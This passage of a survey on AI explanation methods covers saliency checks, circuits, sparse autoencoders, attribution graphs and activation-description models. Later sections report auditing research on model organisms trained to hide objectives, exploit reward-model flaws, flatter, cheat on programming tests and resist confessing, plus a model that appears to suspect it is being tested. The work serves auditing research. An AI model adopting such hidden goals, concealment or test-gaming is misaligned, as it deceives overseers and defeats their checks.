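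Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. Someone debugging a network could see the outline of a bird in such a map and wrongly conclude that the network had learned to recognise birds.

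For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of the bird stayed visible, but the signs of the scores changed, so the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Later work showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. In a picture of a single bird, any reasonable map will highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the object that mattered to the trained model.

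Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, a map of random noise scores very well on these checks because it has nothing in common with any other map. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, the grass is irrelevant both before and after randomisation, and a faithful map should show that. In their own test, which blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation beat the gradient methods.

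A saliency map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomised is useless for finding out what the model has learned, so failing the randomisation test is still a warning, at least on images with several objects. Passing is much weaker evidence about a map's quality. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out that query-based maps pass automatically, because they depend only on the model's outputs, which randomisation ruins. This is a real advantage over methods that have access to the weights but produce maps that barely depend on them, though it doesn't make the query-based maps correct.

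Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long learned list. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared language models with copies that had random weights. They had another model describe each feature and use the description to predict where the feature was active. The descriptions often predicted this about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Features in the later layers of trained models were less tied to single words, but the standard scores did not capture this effect of training.

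*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Versions with frozen random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features in the more realistic setting, and the fourth found 43 percent. All four still reproduced 71 percent of the variation in the data.

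### Is there only one mechanistic explanation?

A mechanistic explanation identifies a simple algorithm that a network carries out and the parts of the network that carry it out. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of units and links that can perform the task alone, and then interpret its parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards.

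They trained a network to compute XOR, using only two hidden layers of three units so that they could check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

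As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't single out one explanation either.

An engineer with the weights knows exactly what the network calculates, so the only uncertainty is about the simplified explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a tiny example. Two units, P and Q, both copy the input, and the output is yes if either unit is 1. P alone reproduces every decision, and so does Q alone, so even the smallest circuit isn't unique. But forcing P to 0 in the full network doesn't change the output, because Q still copies the input. An explanation that mentions only P predicts the wrong result, and only the circuit with both units predicts the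 effects of such interventions correctly. Stricter tests can therefore eliminate some rival explanations, at least in a network this small.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that large language models might behave differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five such models for one copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different links, but links found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The circuits were mostly different samples of one mechanism rather than rival explanations. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test this case by case.

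In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose groups of twelve units that might control a language model's answer to a two-step question, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Changing the whole group switched the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no units in common could each switch the answer alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low. Showing that a group of units can change an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model needs that particular group.

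### Which limits belong to a family?

A limit belongs to a family of explanations if better methods of the same kind could not remove it. Pedagogical explanations have two such limits. They can't distinguish models that give the same output for every input, and they can't rule out rare exceptions without testing nearly every input or assuming something about the model. That assumption can come from inspecting part of the model, as when it is found to have no negative weights.

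Unlike pedagogical methods, decompositional methods have access to all the information about the model, because anyone with the weights can also run it and make every query an outsider could. They are limited by the amount of computation they need and by the difficulty of turning an exact calculation into something a person can understand. The hardness results rule out a method that is fast for every network, but not one that works well on the networks people actually train. When explanations leave out details, several different ones can fit the same model, and how much this matters depends on which interventions the explanation has to predict.

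The other failures are specific to particular methods. The theorem on attributions applies to both SHAP, which needs only queries, and Integrated Gradients, which normally uses the model's internals, so switching families doesn't avoid the problem. Similarly, Guided Backpropagation's poor results don't show that reading weights fails in general.

Neither family can show, for example, how many real applicants have D or whether the people the loan network refuses would have repaid, because the network's weights and outputs do not contain this information.

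## How does the distinction apply to large language models, and does looking inside explain more?

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long. The last layer turns its list into a probability for each possible next token. The distinction between decompositional and pedagogical explanations still applies, and the model's output is the text it returns.

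| Method | What it draws on | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt and comparing answers | text | pedagogical |
| Asking the model for its reasons | text | pedagogical |
| Probe | activations | decompositional |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations | decompositional |
| Model that describes activations in words | activations | decompositional |
| Gradient attribution | weights and activations | decompositional |
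| Attribution graph | weights and activations | decompositional |

The 1990s method of one rule per unit doesn't work for large language models, because a single unit typically has several unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units. Newer methods therefore look for patterns across a whole layer.

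### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests whether a layer's activations contain some particular piece of information, such as whether a task calls for a web search. A researcher runs the model on tasks that do and tasks that don't, records the activations at one layer, and fits a small classifier to them, often

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers, and *p* is the estimated probability that the task needs a search. If the classifier also works on new tasks, the activations contain information about whether a task needs a search.

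The model may still not use information that a probe can read. In the loan network, the sum at h2 is −1 or 2 for applicants with A and 0 or 3 for everyone else. A flexible enough probe could therefore read A from that sum every time, even though A never changes whether h2 fires.

A probe finds only what its user thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, *f*:

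$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The penalty, with strength λ, keeps nearly all features at zero for any one token. A person or another language model then names each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Heap and colleagues' tests on models with random weights showed that these names should be treated with some care.

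*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) combined the two methods by fitting probes to sparse-autoencoder features in two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The probes could predict, before the model acted, whether it needed an outside tool and how risky the call would be. Showing that these features control the tool calls would require changing the features while the model generates text, which the paper leaves for future work.

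### Tracing an answer from Dallas to Austin

Features show which concepts are active, but not how one leads to another. An attribution graph adds the links. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what the model's layers will output instead of rebuilding their input. It covers the layers that process each token separately, and leaves out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.
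2. They put the transcoder in place of the layers it covers. For an 18-layer test model, the largest such replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add correction terms for the remaining errors and fix the attention patterns at their original values. On that prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the original's output.
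4. They calculate what each active feature *s* contributes to each later feature *t* as $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, its activation times the weight of the link. In the loan network, a yes for D would contribute 1 × 3 = 3 to h2.
5. They remove the links and features that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

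Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first worked out that the state is Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path that bypasses Texas.

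The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the Texas step, because the prompt still mentioned only Dallas.

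Without such tests, the graph would be much weaker evidence, because it describes the replacement model, not the original. An attribution graph is therefore a surrogate as well as a decompositional explanation. The usual fidelity score doesn't measure its quality, because the correction terms guarantee a perfect match on the prompt being studied. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small artificial model how the replacement can go wrong. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. Such an error would hide a step like Texas rather than invent one, so the shortcut in the Dallas graph is more suspect than the two-step path.

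The graphs also don't show why the attention layers moved information from one token to another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. As with circuits in small networks, more than one graph may pass the same tests.

### Changing the prompt

The pedagogical counterpart is to edit the prompt and see whether the answer changes. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a single comparison proves little, and researchers have to compare how often a behaviour occurs with each version of the prompt.

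In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure. Their system collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and another model picks out surprising behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time, and proposes an explanation. A separate model judges whether the experiments support it. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

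In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also caused the error, but `multiplier` and `offset` did not. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the experiment, and a programmer could make the error less likely by renaming the inputs. How the names affect the calculation inside Gemma remains unknown.

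### A model's own reasons

Unlike any network in 1995, a language model can answer the question "Why did you say that?" An explanation based on its answer is pedagogical, because anyone can get the answer by asking. It is unusual in that the model is explaining itself, and the model might have learned to give reasons that have nothing to do with its decisions.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model can report on its own workings better than an outsider can, using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained the other model to make the same predictions from the same data. The other model predicted just as well. Earlier experiments on this question had given mixed results.

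Training improved the models' predictions about themselves. On behaviours they hadn't seen in training, two Qwen models predicted their own behaviour almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. They did less well when trained to explain themselves freely. Their explanations helped weak models predict what the Qwen models would do, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

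### Models that put activations into words

Another recent idea is to train one language model to interpret the activations of another. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to answer open-ended questions about activations they receive as input. Earlier models of this kind learned narrower tasks, such as describing what a model's activations encode about its user.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains a language model to describe activations without giving it correct descriptions to learn from. The method uses three copies of the model. One stays unchanged and supplies an activation, a second turns the activation into a description, and a third tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the recovered activation is close to the original. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in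 place of the list of features.

These descriptions are decompositional, but the 1995 scheme did not account for the translator, which is itself a large network that nobody can easily read. The translator can also produce false details. In one example from Anthropic, a description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when the text contained nothing like it. Checking the text easily exposes this error, but a false claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

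More training doesn't reliably fix this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Part of the problem is that the reward compares the original activation with a single recovered one, so descriptions that fit quite different sets of activations can earn the same reward. Chen instead rewarded each description according to the whole range of activations it fits, which preserved the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Every score rose early in training, but some later fell.

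Further training can make activation oracles worse at the subject they are meant to specialise in. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained them on the activations of models that keep a secret word, and some oracles developed blind spots for particular concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a description can be good enough to recover an activation without mentioning what caused the activation or what it will lead to.

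### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game that compared different kinds of access to a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The flaws were fictional and included a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model also learned to hide this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data.

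That result is weaker evidence for looking inside a model than it seems, because there were only four teams and the successful ones had the training data as well as the weights. Anthropic later wrote that the interpretability tools had worked by leading investigators to the training documents that described the flaws.

AI agents can play the game many more times than people can. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents did so 42 percent of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

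Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They tried two query-only methods, having the model write the user's next message and having it complete a text about "the assistant". In the original game, these had revealed something about the flaws in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples, respectively. In the replication they revealed almost nothing. But a sparse autoencoder trained without the special training documents contained a feature that became active whenever the model exploited a flaw, whether by recommending films or by adding needless decimal places. In ordinary use, this feature is active mostly on technical and scientific text. Nobody ran a game with this model, so it is unclear whether an investigator would have understood the feature.

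In a stricter version of the game, Anthropic's auditor had no access to the training data. It found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Internal information clearly helped here, although the auditor still usually failed.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

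All these experiments involve one kind of objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations or on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

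The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | queries | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | queries | 58.0% |
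| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | queries | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator has started, with prompts from a helper model | queries | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | queries | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | queries | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | internals | 22.3% |

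The query-only tools performed best, but they need more access than a customer's chat window provides. Completing raw text, one of these tools, requires bypassing the format that marks who is speaking. It suits models that learned their behaviour from documents, because they tend to write similar text when they continue a passage. On the easiest of those models, it succeeded 86.6 percent of the time.

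The internal tools helped only on those easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and the weaker method against confession. On models with the stronger method, which also penalised confessions directly, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

Some tools had large effects that these averages don't show. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two query-only tools. No internal tool revealed another behaviour, praising only researchers from Anthropic. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write users' messages, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

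### Why useful information can fail to help

AuditBench's agent often did worse when given extra information, though an ideal investigator wouldn't, since it could ignore the information. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their records of the agent's actions suggest several causes.

The agent often left good tools unused. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sometimes the agent had the right clue but couldn't interpret it. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never checked whether the model wrote its solutions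 to fit the tests.

This last problem affects query-only evidence too. Reports of test conversations plainly described one model's growing enthusiasm, and the agent mistook it for flattery.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the value of a tool from the skill of its user. They trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third to give false ones, and a third to give none. The investigator, always the same pair of language models, saw ten decisions and had to predict others. This table gives the percentage it got right.

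| Added to the ten decisions | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking works best if the model tells the truth, which is no surprise. When it doesn't, only gradients and relevance patching, a related method, gave a reliable advantage. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can improve the best possible predictions:

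$$0 \le \text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

*I* measures how much the tool's output *W* reveals about the model's next decision *Y* to someone who already knows the earlier decisions *D*, the stated reasons *V* and the new case *X*. If *V* already gives the model's full rule accurately, *I* is zero for any tool.

The failures in the table have a fairly clear explanation. Gradients depended on whether a fact affected the decision, while scores from the logit lens, which shows which words rank highest at an intermediate layer, depended mostly on which fact it was. An investigator who learns that a model represents a car's colour still doesn't know whether the colour affects the decision.

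Pando also limits the query-only investigator to ten random cases. An investigator who could choose the cases and change one fact at a time would learn much more from ten queries, so the benchmark doesn't compare internal tools with the best possible querying.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Training a model to have a secret can change it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that one group of Pando's models had lost some of their general ability to chat and that their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. They retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to damage to the models.

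Planting can also make internal tools look better than they are, because narrow training often leaves traces of its subject in a model's activations even when the model is processing unrelated text. Karvonen and colleagues describe a simple way to detect a secret word that a model is hiding, which is to look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. This wouldn't have helped with `randomNum`, where the cause was in the prompt.

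They therefore tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The correct answers came from making the edits. An edit counted as effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if the change was at most 15 points.

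None of the three tools improved the predictions for either target model. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't help, and neither did automatically adjusting the prompts and settings overnight. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

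Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowing how a system's parts work together as a whole, because only this lets people anticipate what it will do in new situations. The experiment gives reason to doubt that today's activation readers can provide that knowledge. But it isn't a fair test of Kästner and Crook's argument, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that trace circuits or change activations. Changing activations would have been too close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict.

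People often defend tools that look inside a model by saying that they suggest ideas which other methods can then check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. Guessing is easier once somebody has chosen a case with a known solution, but the cases are still poor evidence that the tool was necessary.

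### What developers do with both kinds of evidence

Developers already use both kinds of evidence when they assess new models. For Claude 4, Anthropic used an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and some of the behaviours it found appear in the system card, the report published with the model. The same agent had found seven out of ten planted behaviours in tests on other models.

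Researchers use internal tools mainly for questions that conversations with the model can't settle. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) use them to look for suspicions or negative emotions that the model doesn't express. The cards mostly hedge these findings, because there is no known answer to check them against.

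Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In one test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, 16 percent of the descriptions the autoencoders produced suggested that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1 percent in real conversations, so the autoencoders don't produce such descriptions everywhere. Finding out whether the suspicion changed what Claude did would require an experiment that removes the suspicion without changing the task.

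Some findings are easier to confirm because researchers can check them against the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers trace this to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Claims about a model's reasoning can't be checked this way, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

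## Can explanations be sorted by the medium in which they are given?

A language model's own stated reasons and the output of a natural language autoencoder are both English text, but only the autoencoder's text draws on the model's activations. Many surveys of explainable AI nevertheless sort explanations by medium. This is easy because anyone can tell a picture from a paragraph, while finding out where an explanation's information came from requires knowing how it was produced.

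### What the schemes group together

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides post hoc explanations into text, visualisations, local explanations and examples. Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, keep these four and add simplification and feature relevance. Only text and visualisation are media. "Local" describes how much of the model an explanation covers, simplification produces a surrogate model, and feature relevance can take the form of numbers, a chart or a sentence.

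Vilone and Longo (2021) come closer to a pure list of media in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*. They reviewed more than 200 papers and sorted the methods by whether their explanations were numerical, rule-based, textual, visual or mixed. They wanted to help people pick a suitable format. Numbers, for example, are compact, but many people find them dull and hard to understand.

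Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) give a longer list in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, deliberately ignoring how a method constructs its explanations. Their 14 types include decision rules, decision trees, feature importance, heat maps, prototypes (representative examples) and text.

Some methods, such as counterfactual explanations, are hard to place in either scheme. Vilone and Longo put them in two categories. They classify Feature Tweaking as numerical because it returns the size of the change, and DiCE as "mixed" because it returns altered inputs, whose format depends on the data. Nauta and colleagues don't give counterfactuals a separate type because counterfactuals can take any of the listed forms.

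The same method can also produce different types of explanation for different data. Nauta and colleagues require a heat map to have at least two dimensions, so layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a heat map for a photograph but feature importance for the four answers on the loan form.

### The same content in another medium

These difficulties arise because the schemes mix the medium with the content. For example, the applicant with yes for A, B and D had Shapley values of 0.34 for D, 0.26 each for A and B, and −0.11 for C. The bank could print these numbers, draw them as bars, colour in the boxes on the form, or write "D helped you most, followed by A and B, while C counted slightly against you." The content would be the same each time, apart from some lost precision.

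Conversely, one medium can carry quite different content. Text can describe an influence ("D helped you most"), state a counterfactual ("Without B we would have refused you"), or give an example ("A customer with the same answers repaid her loan").

Rules are harder to classify. A rule's content is a condition and what follows from it, but the bank can write this as a sentence or draw it as a branch of a tree.

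Nauta and colleagues separate content from presentation when they list the qualities of a good explanation. They class correctness under content, and "composition", meaning format and organisation, under presentation. Their list of explanation types mixes the two, since it includes both feature importance, which is a kind of content, and text, which is a medium.

### The same medium from another source

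The medium also doesn't reliably indicate what access to the model a method needs. Each row of this table has a method that needs only the model's outputs and another that uses its internals.

| Medium | Outputs only | Internals |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Kernel SHAP | Concept activation vectors |
| Rules | TREPAN | DeepRED |
| Text | Asking a language model for its reasons | Most-Weighted-Path |
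| Picture | LIME | LRP |

Concept activation vectors use a hidden layer's activations to measure how sensitive an answer such as "zebra" is to a concept such as stripes. Most-Weighted-Path starts at a network's output, follows the link with the largest weight back through each layer, and produces a sentence about the input it reaches.

The paper that introduced Most-Weighted-Path also introduced a method that compares training examples instead of following weights. Vilone and Longo quote a sentence produced by this second method, in which a smart kitchen estimates that someone is sad because they are eating chocolate. The sentence adds that eating chocolate is 50 percent more frequent in that emotional state. Someone who reads only "you are sad because you are eating chocolate" can't tell whether the reason came from the network's weights or from statistics about other people.

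Two explanations can use the same kind of picture and still give different information. Suppose the bank colours in the loan form of the applicant with A, B and D, using darker colours for higher scores. Her LRP scores were 3 for D, 1 for B and 0 for both A and C, so A stays blank. If LIME counts only her own form and the forms with one answer removed, it gives A, B and D a weight of 1 each, so all three are equally dark. Only the LIME picture shows that she would have been refused without A.

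Vilone and Longo record whether a method is model-agnostic, which they define as not considering internal components such as weights. But their table of model-agnostic visual methods includes LRP, which needs the weights and activations. They list TREPAN among the methods for neural networks, where Craven and Shavlik first used it, although it only queries the model. An outside auditor without access to the weights who relied on these tables might choose LRP, which she couldn't run, and overlook TREPAN.

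Sorting by form is more useful for choosing tests. Nauta and colleagues drew the boundaries between their types partly according to which tests apply. For example, a researcher can measure the length of a list of rules by counting its conditions, and can test a heat map by deleting the highlighted parts of the image one by one and seeing how quickly the output changes.

Such guidance was needed. Of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, a third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples, and only 22 percent included a user study.

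Even so, interpreting a test's result can require knowing the explanation's source. For example, Nauta and colleagues recommend the weight-randomisation test for heat maps, but heat maps made by querying the model pass it automatically.

### Four ways to explain a refusal

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues tested how people react to different content in a single medium. They wrote fictional cases that all ended badly for the person concerned, about loans, promotions at work, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts.

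In one scenario, a computer denies a driver called Sarah the cheapest insurance. She is 35, has driven for 17 years, and does a fifth of her driving at night. The explanations came in four styles, all in plain text.

| Style | Example for Sarah | Enough to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Night trips raised your predicted chance of an accident (++), and your age lowered it (−−−) | queries |
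| Sensitivity | With 10 percent or less night driving, you would have qualified | queries |
| Case-based | Claire, a similar driver, had an accident in the following year | training data |
| Demographic | 29 percent of female drivers qualified | records of decisions |

The case-based example shows how much the meaning of "pedagogical" had changed. Binns and colleagues describe their study as one of pedagogical explanations, but Claire's accident is a fact about Claire, not an output of the model, and would be the same if the insurer used a different model.

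In the first of their three studies, they interviewed 19 people, who thought aloud as they judged 15 cases. Some objected to any decision based on statistics about other people. Several wanted explanations to include what the person could do next, and one complained that demographic figures gave "no information you can do anything with". Another worried that people would learn to game the algorithm.

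The second study had 325 online participants in five groups of 65. Each group saw only one style, or no explanation, across 12 cases. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style made a significant difference only to the ratings of appropriate factors and, for loans, of fairness.

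In the third study, 65 people saw all four explanation styles for the same person, as if four lenders or insurers had turned that person down. This time, the style affected ratings of whether the decision was fair and based on appropriate factors, for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected ratings of whether the outcome was deserved. Case-based explanations were rated worst, most consistently when compared with sensitivity-based ones.

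About 65 people rated each style in both online studies, so a larger sample doesn't explain the stronger effects in the third study. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and pay more attention to the case, while comparing styles makes their differences stand out. Participants who saw four styles side by side may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to prefer some over others.

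An applicant who receives one refusal letter is in much the same position as the participants in the second study. A bank that chose a letter style by showing customers all four might therefore expect a bigger effect than it would get.

Binns and colleagues invented the explanations in their studies instead of generating them from a model, so we can't tell from the results whether any style helps people understand a real model. Every explanation was also text, so the differences in the results come from the content, or perhaps from the length and layout of the text, but not from the medium.

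The same kind of content can also do well on one measure and worse on another. Sensitivity-based explanations, which are counterfactuals, did comparatively well on fairness. But in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which also used loan decisions, people understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on each feature's influence.

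### Does the medium itself matter?

An experiment has to keep the content the same to isolate the effect of the medium. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants read a university student's record, predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases.

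The analysis covered 283 people. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw how important each fact about the student was, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

People spent about four times as long on their second decision with a text explanation as with no explanation, and about three times as long with a chart. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, the odds that they would switch to it were 6.5 times as high with text and 4.9 times as high with a chart. Highlighting had no significant effect.

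These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 22 for text. The estimate for text also applies only to people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, the same statistical model gives about 1.8.

Persuasion is useful only if the advice is right. Among people new to AI, text led 77 percent to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was right and they were wrong, but also 73 percent when they were right and the AI was wrong. The text made them trust the AI without helping them notice its mistakes. More experienced participants did better with text, following right advice 51 percent of the time and wrong advice 37 percent. But with bar charts, they followed wrong advice slightly more often (59 percent) than right advice (53 percent).

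Many participants hardly read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of them, telling people to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent missed it. That was an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so there was little reason to read on. Across all cases, accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before participants saw the AI's advice to 72.3 percent afterwards, which is no better than accepting the AI's answer every time.

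The comparison between media also has a weakness. The groups with highlighting or no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's predictions. The text and chart groups used a real model, with explanations calculated by SHAP. So only the difference between text and chart can be attributed to the medium with much confidence, and that difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

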